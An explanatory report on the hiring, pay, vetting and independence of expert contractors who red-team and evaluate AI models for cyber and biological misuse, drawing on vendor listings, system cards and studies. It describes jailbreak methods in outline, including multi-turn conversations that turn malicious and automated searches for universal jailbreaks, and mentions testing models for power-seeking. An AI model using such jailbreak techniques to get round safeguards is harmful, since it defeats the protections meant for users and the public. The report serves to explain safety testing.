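# Expert contractors in AI safety evaluation: hiring, working conditions and ethics

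## What expert contractors do when an AI model is tested

Expert contractors in AI safety evaluation are specialists, such as penetration testers, virologists and chemists, whom AI companies pay by the hour or by the task to attack a model, write tests for it and judge its answers. Penetration testers usually break into a client's computer systems so that the client can repair them. On an AI contract, they try to get a chatbot to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), then judge how useful it would be to a criminal. That depends on whether the exploit would work against a real system, how much repair it needs if not, and how skilled the criminal is. It might greatly help a beginner who copies other people's scripts, while an experienced intruder could have written something better in an afternoon. Handshake, a careers platform that now also sells expert work to AI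 companies, advertised this job in *AI Red Teamer, Cybersecurity* (2026).

The main buyers are frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them reach specialists through data vendors such as Handshake, Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit people and sell their judgements, test tasks or attack attempts. The lab usually wants an estimate of uplift, meaning how much closer a model's help brings a user to causing harm. It uses that estimate when deciding what the model should refuse and which safeguards to add.

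### Four kinds of work

The best-known kind of testing is AI red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output so that developers can fix or measure the weakness. An input that gets a model to break its own safety rules is called a jailbreak. Handshake's security testers look for jailbreaks in long conversations, where the first messages set up an innocent context and a later one turns malicious. They also play attackers of different skill levels, because an answer that is useless to an expert may still help a novice. Much of the work involves dual-use knowledge, such as how a security flaw works, which a defender needs in order to patch it and an intruder needs in order to exploit it. The testers score each answer against a harm taxonomy, a written list of the harm categories they must cover, and explain what the model got right and wrong.

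Other contractors write tests instead of attacking models. In Mercor's *Cybersecurity Expert* role, people with at least five years as security engineers or security chiefs invent incidents like those a large company faces and write the report a good professional would produce. They then write a rubric, the criteria a grader uses to score a model's answer. Mercor wants rubrics that distinguish security judgement from knowledge that a candidate could memorise for a certification exam.

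Biologists do something similar, and their work shows why people who write these tests need lab experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out protocols they had used themselves. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change at least several steps, because OpenAI wanted procedures that nobody could find online. The scientists then added a mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. The model has to work out the cause. After other experts had reviewed the material, the set contained 52 protocols with three questions each.

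The third job is grading model answers. In Mercor's *Cybersecurity Research Expert* role, contractors check whether a model's account of a software vulnerability is correct and whether anyone could exploit the flaw in practice. Safety work adds another judgement. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), three security experts with an average of over five years' practical experience labelled model answers by misuse risk, which the study ties to how much extra effort someone would need to turn the answer into a working harmful capability. A script with one wrong line may therefore be riskier than a correct explanation of a flaw, because an attacker might fix the script in ten minutes but need weeks to make use of the explanation.

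Finally, experts take the tests themselves to provide a human baseline, the score that skilled people achieve on the same task as the model. Without one, GPT-6 Astra's 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench would be hard to interpret. Twelve independent scientists with doctorates also took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the group's 80th percentile score. Twelve people is a small sample, but the comparison affects how OpenAI treats the model. OpenAI counted Astra above the threshold on three of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and as a precaution it treats the model as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Academic groups collect baselines too. A Stanford project, described in Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, offers expert hackers a flat 2,000 dollars for about ten hours to study how they solve complex security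 tasks.

### Why labs need specialists

Much misuse testing needs no human testers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) covers expert red teaming, automated tests and human uplift trials, in which one group works with a model and a control group works without it. Automated tests are broad and repeatable, but they are poor at imitating a real attempt at misuse, in which a person reads an answer, notices what is missing and asks again.

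Contractors need expertise to judge the model's answers. A general rater, a contractor who scores ordinary chatbot answers and needs no specialist qualification, can tell whether a reply is clear, polite and on topic. But if a virology protocol has numbered steps, plausible temperatures and a confident tone, the same rater cannot tell that a missing step will kill the culture. Nor can the rater distinguish code that would get into a real network from code that only looks dangerous. The rater may therefore report nonsense as a grave danger, or miss the one detail an attacker needed in a short, dull paragraph.

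Handshake's *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, calls for graduate-level training or its equivalent. Handshake wants people who can see at once whether an answer has crossed "from textbook to actionable". They must also know the open literature well enough to tell whether the model has added anything to it.

Studies comparing lay and expert graders on other subjects also provide evidence that unqualified graders make mistakes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and trained experts' ratings of the same conversations. The median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the crowd workers gave higher average marks on 18 of the 21 qualities rated. The degree of expertise also matters. In *Deep Research,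 Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them, and those working near their own field deferred to the AI significantly more often than those working within it. Neither study involved pathogens or malware, so they are little help in estimating how often an unqualified grader would misjudge an exploit.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the models now outperform the specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, even within the virologists' own sub-fields. In its own experiment, novices worked with language models for up to 13 hours and beat the expert baseline on several tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models independently, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol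 Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

SecureBio nevertheless had its own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians question the model by hand. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but that a person still had to supply judgement and perspective. With the external filters switched off, they also found that it volunteered potentially hazardous material, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. A test with an answer key would have missed this, because it covers only the questions someone has written. The case for using specialists is therefore now weakest for questions with one right answer, and strongest where someone must weigh an open-ended reply or draw on unpublished experience. But even there, a specialist who scores below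 the model may miss its subtler errors, and OpenAI had warned in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that people would need more and more knowledge to judge the risk of a model's output correctly.

Human experts still attack models alongside automated tools. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. It also used expert humans and outside testers. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, gave one reason to combine people with automated search. In a field with no earlier data or templates, human experts have to write the first examples for an automated attacker to learn from.

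### Three groups of workers

Reports on "AI trainers" or "red teamers" often group together people whose work and contract terms have little in common. An expert contractor is someone hired by the hour or by the task for specialist knowledge, but not employed by the lab. Most hold a qualification in a subject, but some specialize in attacking models. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)* (2026) lists subject expertise as a bonus, asks for a feel for adversarial prompts, and welcomes people from improvised theatre or puzzle design.

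Labs also employ their own red teamers. Much like Handshake's contractor, the employee described in OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* judges whether an attacker could really carry out the attack, how reliably, and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The employee also builds the automated testing tools, works with the teams that turn a finding into a decision, and receives a salary of 198,000 to 320,000 dollars plus equity.

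General raters make up the remaining group, though the same person can do both expert work and general rating. Katya, the pseudonym of a former journalist and marketing writer in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI, took a contract through Mercor to write sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. The project ended within days. She then moved to general rating, also through Mercor, scoring conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Expert work pays far more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives Mercor's figures as 111 dollars an hour for its average expert and 31 for the average AI trainer.

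*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) divides earlier studies by whether the participants were expert red teamers, domain experts or crowdworkers. This division is by skill and doesn't show who employed them. A "domain expert" could be a contractor, a salaried scientist or an academic helping out. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* included staff of outsourced red-teaming firms, among others. Volunteers and independent evaluators such as SecureBio's staff fall outside all three groups. A result from salaried staff may not hold for people on hourly contracts, so the later sections name the group each study sampled.

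### Two meanings of "offensive"

The word "offensive" also causes confusion. In everyday English it describes material that is hateful, obscene or disturbing, but in computer security it describes techniques of attack, such as writing malware or breaking into a network. Code can be offensive in this second sense without containing anything upsetting.

Handshake attaches a content warning to both kinds of job. Its security testers will deal with "offensive cybersecurity content", meaning malware, exploits and intrusion methods. Its generalists will encounter violence, self-harm, hate speech, sexually explicit material and scenarios involving child safety, and will have to generate some of it themselves. The company tells the generalists that support resources are available, and promises the security testers strict ethical guidelines. The difference makes some sense, because the generalists'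 material can mainly distress the person who reads it, while the security material raises the question of what a person may do with the knowledge. But the generalist contract also covers cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so one contractor may handle both kinds of material in the same week.

### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the US military was using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

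Computer security borrowed the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up teams to play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of outside professionals to do much the same. Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which a tester looks for holes in a particular system. A red team starts from an adversary with certain aims and methods, and maps what that adversary could exploit.

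The practice reached generative AI around 2022. That year, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project at Anthropic in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and then judged the results themselves. To test GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that police abuse on online platforms. Later that year, over 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at DEF CON, a hacker convention. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teams of the period drew on contracted experts, employees, volunteers and crowdworkers. Gillespie and colleagues note that labs often rewarded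 outside experts with prestige, free access to models or job prospects instead of money.

Majumdar and colleagues object that military red teams questioned the plan itself, while AI red teams mostly look for faults in a model that already exists. Contractors have an even narrower task, since the model and the harm taxonomy are already in place and their contract doesn't cover whether the model should be built.

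Money became the normal reward from about 2024, as the market for experts grew. According to 凤凰网, the market grew because chatbots trained on ordinary raters' scores sounded clever but were unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, founded by three 19-year-olds in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, received so many requests from AI developers for such professionals that it changed its business. Handshake opened its own AI data business in 2025.

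## How AI labs buy expert testing

### One order, from lab to worker

A lab that wants to know how much its next model would help an unskilled criminal break into a company's network can hire security testers through a data vendor. The vendor finds, checks and pays the testers, so the lab doesn't have to do this itself for a job that may last three weeks. Labs and vendors rarely publish their contracts, but job listings and OpenAI's description of its own campaigns show most of the hiring chain.

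The lab begins with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system, how, and against whom. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans testing by outsiders. OpenAI's staff write down what they don't yet know about the model and which threats the testers should consider. They choose the version of the model that testers will attack, then prepare an interface, instructions and often a set format for recording results. For hacking, they want to know where the model changes an attack's speed, accuracy or cost, or the expertise it requires. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often lets testers explore freely. A vendor probably needs tighter instructions, because its reviewers must check many people's work against the same written standard.

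The vendor then recruits the testers. At Mercor, an AI interviewer questions each applicant by video for about 20 minutes. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, selected applicants then go through identity and background checks, accept terms of work, fill in a tax form, and sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and assigns intellectual property. On some projects, contractors also get a login to client tools such as Slack, so they may work all day in a lab's software without being its employees.

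Vendors check the work before they deliver it. At Snorkel AI, a smaller vendor, experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and AI models and agents do much of the laborious checking, its chief executive told Reuters (*Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, 2026).

Depending on what it ordered, the lab receives attack transcripts, graded answers or new test tasks. A useful transcript includes the tester's notes as well as the conversation. OpenAI's testers commonly record the category of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale, and their reasons for choosing that level. With these notes, someone at the lab who has never written malware can see why the tester thought a half-working script was dangerous, and can ask another expert to check the reasoning.

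The vendor keeps the difference between what the lab pays and what the experts receive. In early 2024 Mercor reportedly added about 35% to a contractor's pay, which gave it 26% of the client's bill. Its share has since grown. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents, gives a gross margin of about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, with roughly two-thirds of revenue going to contractors. If contractors' pay is Mercor's only direct cost, the markup on that pay was about 37% in 2025 and 49% in the second quarter of 2026.

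Vendors that sell people's time make limited profit because most of the money goes to the workers, so some prefer to sell finished data. Snorkel's chief executive said selling data lets the company pay experts more and still protect its margins. micro1, which began as an AI recruiting service, can sell some of its datasets to several customers at a gross margin of 80 to 90%, according to Inc. Russia, citing an August 2026 TechCrunch report.

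A lab that orders a private set of attacks normally expects to own them, while a vendor that builds a dataset for resale keeps ownership of it. An expert who has signed over the rights would not normally share in later sales. Reuse suits training data better than safety tests, because a model's high score on a test means little once its developer has trained it on the answers.

### Four routes to an expert

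Labs can also reach experts without a data vendor. The alternatives differ mainly in who controls the choice of tester and the result.

| Route | Who chooses the testers | Who pays them | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | The vendor, to the lab's specification | The vendor, out of the lab's fee | Usually the lab; the vendor for data it resells |
| A lab's own network | The lab | The lab | The lab |
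| Specialist testing organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Depends on the agreement; some publish their own reports |
| Competition or bounty | The organiser, from those who apply | The organiser, usually for successful entries | Usually the organiser |

In 2023 OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts, to depend less on one-off searches before each major release. It invited people from 26 fields, from chemistry and law to child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. OpenAI chose members for each project, and a member might work as little as five hours in a year.

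OpenAI accepted applications to its Red Teaming Network until 1 December 2023. It paid members for their time under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the worker to reveal the client, the task or the findings. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that red-teaming work might stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI published many findings in its system cards and chose which ones to include.

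Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI a year later, explained how the company matched people to models. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they had seen early test results and knew which abilities to expect. Outside experts could then add areas or make them more specific. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it put more weight on experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how images represent people. Education, age, gender, location and language could also affect the choice of testers.

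What testers find depends on the version they get. With an early model that has no safeguards, they can show the worst it is capable of, though their findings may be out of date by release. With a later version, they can show which attacks still get past the safeguards.

The interface also affects what testers can do. Access through code lets them run prompts in bulk, while the consumer product shows how the public would encounter a problem. OpenAI has also used a feedback platform that displays several answers side by side and has testers answer set questions about them. This produces more uniform data but steers testers toward specific tasks.

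After a testing campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each troubling example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Outside testers supply evidence for that decision but don't make it, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

Testers' prompts can remain useful after a campaign ends, however. Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps involving sexual images, self-harm and pictures that could mislead people. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden request. OpenAI can cheaply repeat this test on later models. Testers also find faults that no policy describes. After red teamers reported that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes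 imitated the user's voice when answering, OpenAI built safeguards and tests against this behavior.

Specialist testing organisations, such as SecureBio and FAR.AI, use their own testers and methods. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol under its own name, which a vendor's contractor under an NDA could not have done. But SecureBio depended on OpenAI for access before release, so OpenAI could decide whether the test happened.

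Some specialist firms work for clients other than the models' developers. Trajectory Labs advertised for an *AI Red Teamer* on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. The contractor would attack models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for an unnamed security start-up. The job took at least 30 hours a week, and applicants had to complete a practical challenge. In such arrangements, the developer may not have ordered the test and may never see the result.

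OpenAI controls its biology bounties from entry to award. Its job listing *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes the work as part of a salaried post that requires at least eight years' technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist reviews applications, invites known experts and keeps the challenge questions up to date. The specialist also leads the final review of how severe and new a finding is before OpenAI makes an award.

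Bounties also change what the lab pays for. An hourly tester earns the same whether an attack succeeds or fails, and a hundred failures by a good tester are some evidence that a safeguard works. A bounty hunter who fails has little reason to write up the attempt, so the lab may receive a few impressive successes without knowing how much effort went into the attacks that failed.

### How large the vendors are

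The gross revenue that vendors publish includes the money they pass on to their contractors, and an annualised figure is usually a recent month multiplied by twelve. In August 2026, for example, micro1 had annualised gross revenue of 500 million dollars, of which it kept 150 to 200 million after paying its contractors.

Vendors' revenue also comes from different services. Forbes reported in 2026 that Scale AI had shifted investment away from data labelling towards building AI applications for large companies and government, so part of its revenue is unrelated to expert testing. None of the totals below separates safety testing from the wider trade in training data and evaluation.

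The latest total for Mercor comes from its chief executive, Brendan Foody, quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The Surge AI figure comes from *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025), which relied on Forbes.

| Vendor | Latest revenue figure (US dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 3 billion, annualised gross, November 2026 | NDTV |
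| Surge AI | 1.2 billion in 2024 | Nguyen |
| Handshake | Over 1 billion, annualised gross, passed earlier in 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Scale AI | Just under 1 billion in 2025 | Forbes |
| micro1 | 500 million, annualised gross, August 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Turing | About 300 million, annualised, early 2025 | Contrary Research |

*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a 2025 figure of 1.4 billion dollars for Surge, but the article appeared in a little-known outlet and the figure may be unreliable. The Turing figure is old for such a fast-moving market.

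Headcounts are even less reliable. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, counted more than a million contractors in 2025. Brendan Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The company's payouts make that hard to believe. In mid-2026 Mercor said it paid its network 4 million dollars a day and that its skilled professionals earned more than 95 dollars an hour on average. At that rate, 4 million dollars buys about 42,000 hours, or a full working day for some 5,000 people.

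Even if everyone earned 31 dollars an hour, the average given earlier for Mercor's AI trainers, the total would be about 130,000 hours. The five million must therefore be mostly people who have registered, many of whom get little or no work. Contrary Research gives a more believable number of a little over 30,000 active contractors in October 2025, when Mercor was paying out about 1.5 million dollars a day. The long register is still useful because a lab that wants a virologist with experience of one technique needs a large pool to search.

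### A few large customers

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published that July, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's top customers. If one of them cut its spending or built its own expert network, Mercor would lose a large customer and its contractors could lose their projects.

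Losing a customer is a real danger for Mercor, though it has already survived one such loss. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and 茄子 reported in July that it had not returned. In November, Foody still reported gross sales of 250 million dollars for the latest month, from more than 100 customers. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI start-ups and large corporations making up most of the rest. It made that forecast for investors while raising money, so it is best read as a plan.

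In June 2025 Meta, a Scale AI customer, paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49% of the company. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, were also Scale customers. Meta could learn from their orders which skills their next models lacked and which risks worried them.

Scale tried to reassure them by telling CNBC that Meta would have no voting rights and would not see Scale's business information or data, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ ја прекинува соработката со „Scale AI*, a Macedonian summary of CNBC's reporting. However, Wang's position weakens this reassurance, because Scale AI (2026) described him as chairman of its board when it announced a new chief executive in July 2026.

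OpenAI stopped working with Scale that same June, but Meta's investment may not have been the cause. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the investment had not influenced the decision, that the company had been winding the work down for six to twelve months, and that it wanted suppliers who better understood what the newest models required. Google was also reportedly leaving and declined to comment. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* (2026) reports that several longtime customers, including rivals of Meta, halted their business with Scale after the investment. The timing suggests that the investment mattered, though it may only have hastened OpenAI's exit.

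Scale cut 14% of its workforce about a month after its deal with Meta, yet its 2025 revenue rose from 870 million dollars to just under 1 billion. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, calls 2025 the company's best year. That growth does not show that the labs stayed as customers, since Scale was also winning corporate and government work. In early December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which serves the big AI companies, and said it was restructuring to suit their changing needs.

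Scale AI's *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* also claims that 90% of the leading builders of generative AI are "powered by Scale". The claim includes no dates or amounts, so it could cover a lab that bought a small dataset and then stopped buying.

When a vendor does safety testing, its ties to other companies can put more than commercial secrets at risk. Its files may contain working jailbreaks for a model that millions of people use, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. Information can also leave a vendor without a change of ownership. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor. Labs can spread their work among several vendors to avoid relying on one, but each additional vendor holds another set of sensitive files.

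### Whether a vendor makes testing more independent

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of four reasons to use outside testers, because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI likewise included "no conflicts of interest" among the criteria for its network. But OpenAI selected the members, paid them and decided whether to call them again. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers often have research or business interests and can gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. A tester who values that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

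A vendor puts some distance between a lab and its testers. The vendor's recruiters choose the individuals, so lab staff can't simply call back the testers they found agreeable. A contractor who deals only with the vendor has less reason to please the lab in the hope of a job or early access. A vendor with a hundred customers also risks less by annoying one of them than a vendor with three, which is a reason to welcome Mercor's plan to sell more widely.

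But the lab still writes the questions, picks the version of the model and receives the results, and the vendor wants more work from the lab. A contractor who thinks the harm taxonomy leaves out the most dangerous category can tell a project manager, who may not pass it on. In OpenAI's own network, an expert could raise it with the people running the campaign.

Vendors have another conflict of interest that individual experts mostly avoid. Foody has described Mercor's business as organising people "to build evals and training data for every frontier lab", so the same company may help both train and test a model. The same pool of chemists might write the examples that train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and later write the requests that test it. The model may then do well because it has learned how those chemists phrase things, but fail against an attacker who phrases them differently.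 A vendor could reduce the problem by using different experts for training and testing, but a lab would have to ask for that and check that it was done.

OpenAI accurately described its network as a complement to third-party audits, and testing through a vendor should be given no more weight than that. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set outside the company and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. Hiring through Mercor or Surge provides neither. An organisation that can publish its own findings, as SecureBio did, is more independent than a vendor, even though it relies on the lab for access, because the lab can't keep an unwelcome result private.

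This judgement is based on contracts and incentives, and a direct test would be better evidence. Researchers could give a vendor's contractors and an outside organisation the same access to the same model, then compare the problems each group found with those in the lab's published safety report.

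## How experts are recruited and vetted

A virologist who signs up with a data vendor to test chatbots will probably talk to an automated system before any person. Mercor publishes instructions for applicants for each step, and its 2026 listings show which specialists its clients want. Most of the process checks applicants' identity and experience, and much less of it tests whether they can break a model or judge its output.

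### From listing to project

Mercor posts some listings for particular projects and keeps one listing per field permanently open, because projects start at short notice. Its *Cybersecurity Experts* listing has closed, and the page now redirects to the permanent listing for software engineers, which Mercor says covers the same expertise. The permanent listing "does not accept or reject candidates", since applicants join a pool and wait. The redirects can be crude, as when the closed *AI Red Teamer* page sends visitors to a pool for data analysts.

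Contractors also share Mercor's job listings because the company pays them for referrals. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, this has contributed to a flood of postings on LinkedIn.

Applicants then upload a résumé. Mercor asks for a text-based PDF of one or two pages with plain headings, so that its system can read it. People who apply through LinkedIn also have their profile screened against the role's requirements, and some do not pass.

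Applicants then take an automated interview, which Mercor's *AI Interview* describes as the "only method for screening candidates". Software transcribes and scores their answers. They keep their faces visible to the camera, and some must share their whole screen. Applicants can't ask for a human interviewer or see the transcript. They may retake the interview up to three times, but Mercor considers only the latest attempt and gives no individual feedback. The result carries over to any other role that uses the same interview.

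Many roles also require a skills test, such as a written form, a multiple-choice quiz or a practical task. Mercor bans AI help, collaboration and copying from outside sources, and it disables copy-and-paste in some tests. Human reviewers may check the answers. Anyone who passes a test that Mercor recommends becomes a candidate for new roles that use that test, even without applying.

Some projects then offer a paid trial. Mercor's *Work Trials* describes a four-to-six-hour task that resembles the real project. The project lead reviews the work before deciding on a contract. Each person can do only one trial, however many offers they receive, so someone who did a trial for a code-grading project would presumably join a later jailbreaking project without one.

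Experts verify their identity when they are offered work. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, the expert photographs a passport or other official document and records a short video, turning their head left and right. An outside company, Persona, processes both and rejects photographs of documents displayed on a screen. Most experts repeat these steps for each new offer. A separate background check usually takes about a week.

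Applicants confirm where they work from, and face a further check of their work authorisation only if the trial requires it. But Mercor's listings exclude people on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, or on STEM OPT, which lets foreign science graduates work in the US after their degree. Many foreign scientists in American laboratories hold one or the other, so the rule excludes some well-qualified biologists.

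People in the standing pool may wait a week or several months for a project. Mercor also makes "Instant Offers" to people its matching system selects because their earlier interviews, tests and availability fit a new listing. The invitation to a project states the rate, hours and client, so an expert may pass every general check before learning which company the work is for. Hiring can then move fast. In mid-2026, one Mercor listing for security engineers in AI safety showed 108 hires in a month.

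### What the listings demand

Mercor has sometimes required cybersecurity experts to have passed the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), a well-known practical exam in which candidates break into practice machines and write a report on how they did it. One example is its listing *Cybersecurity Expert (OSCP Required)*. TryApplyNow's *Cybersecurity Professional*, a listing for similar work, required the OSCP, a degree and at least two years' experience.

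For its most demanding security work, Mercor treats the OSCP certification as "nice to have" and requires several harder credentials. These include a place in a top team at capture-the-flag contests, where competitors break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and a CVE, the public identifier for a newly reported software flaw. Mercor also accepts published papers, research at a respected laboratory, and findings from bug bounties, under which companies such as Google and Microsoft pay outsiders who report flaws. A CVE in widely used software is stronger evidence of skill than the OSCP, which tests attacks on a practice network, because the holder found a flaw in a product that many others had already examined.

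Other security work requires experts to judge people's intentions. For Mercor's *informatics security consultant* (2026), a contract of two to three weeks, experts read flagged AI conversations about ransomware, worms and exploits, then label them to improve the classifiers that detect misuse. They must be able to "distinguish legitimate security work from genuine attack intent". The code alone is often not enough to tell, because a student and a criminal may both ask for a working exploit for the same old flaw. The expert must also look for clues such as a named victim or a request to avoid detection. Even very good experts will sometimes be wrong, because a careful criminal can phrase a request the way a student would.

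Mercor's *Cybersecurity Non-Professional (Red Team)* listing is for people who are interested in security but have never worked in it, who use chatbots well, and who have completed Mercor's own Red Team Academy certificate. Mercor gives no reason in the listing, but such a project could show how much a model helps an unskilled attacker, which a professional can only guess. The certificate makes the test slightly less realistic, since someone who has taken a course in attacking models is no longer an ordinary beginner.

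Recruiters of biology experts screen candidates mainly by doctorate. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*, an AI safety role, accepts a finished or unfinished doctorate and requires "sound judgment around biosecurity" and the handling of dual-use information. It requires no experience with AI, and red teaming is only an advantage. Mercor does not explain in the listing how it tests that judgement. ActiveFence, which sells safety services for online platforms and AI, advertised similar work in *Freelancer, Virology Expert, GenAI Prompts Review*. It required an advanced degree in virology and preferred a doctorate.

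Mercor's *Virologist* also requires candidates to be a "U.S. person" located in a Five Eyes country (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which share intelligence). In US law, "U.S. person" generally means a citizen or permanent resident. Mercor gives no reason for the requirement, but export controls are a likely one, because they restrict sharing some sensitive technology with foreigners even inside the United States.

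Not all of Mercor's sensitive work has this condition. Its *AI Safety Red Teamer* job, which covers cyber and biosecurity among other subjects, is open to people in the United States and 39 European countries. A German biologist in Berlin could apply for that job but not the virology one, while an American virologist in Canada could apply only for the virology one. The restrictions probably reflect each client's requests or legal obligations, and they don't amount to a common security standard.

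General red teaming draws on a much wider range of people. *AI Safety Red Teamer* accepts degrees in journalism, psychology, public policy or chemistry, with at least five years' relevant experience. For its general *AI Red Teamer* role, Mercor required red-teaming experience and listed psychology, acting and writing as useful for "unconventional adversarial thinking". Actors can stay in a false character, which helps when an attack depends on a believable story.

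Some recruiters also select for language skills. Serendipath's *Cybersecurity Risk Analyst* advertises a red-teaming job for native-level speakers of English and German, and Brenxor's *AI Red Team Specialist* calls for English and Hebrew. A native speaker can try slang and indirect phrasings that a translated test would miss, and can tell whether the model's answer is harmful in that language.

Of these listings, Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* comes closest to asking for proof of the skill itself. Applicants need a "demonstrated ability" to find failures in language models or other machine-learning systems, through red teaming, security research or rigorous evaluation. The role is also unusual because it is a full-time job in the United States with a staffing company, and because its purpose is to build hard benchmark tasks from model mistakes that are easy to miss. The listing is therefore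 little evidence of how Mercor picks people to elicit dangerous material.

### The people who break models

The fullest account of people who are good at this work comes from outside the vendors. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were deliberately making language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. The researchers first approached the people most active in jailbreaking discussions on Slack, Discord and Twitter, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

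The 28 participants' jobs ranged from senior research scientist and penetration tester to game designer, artist and stock-keeper on a cannabis farm. Fourteen had a postgraduate degree, eight of them a doctorate. Four had finished only high school, dropped out of community college or described themselves as self-taught. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

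Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as manual, non-malicious work aimed at finding a model's limits. Most of the people they studied took it up out of curiosity and for fun, and some out of concern about the harm that models might do. The work also depended on a community whose members copied and changed each other's prompts, shared the results and carefully credited the source. Several talked of spells and alchemy, because they often couldn't explain why a prompt worked.

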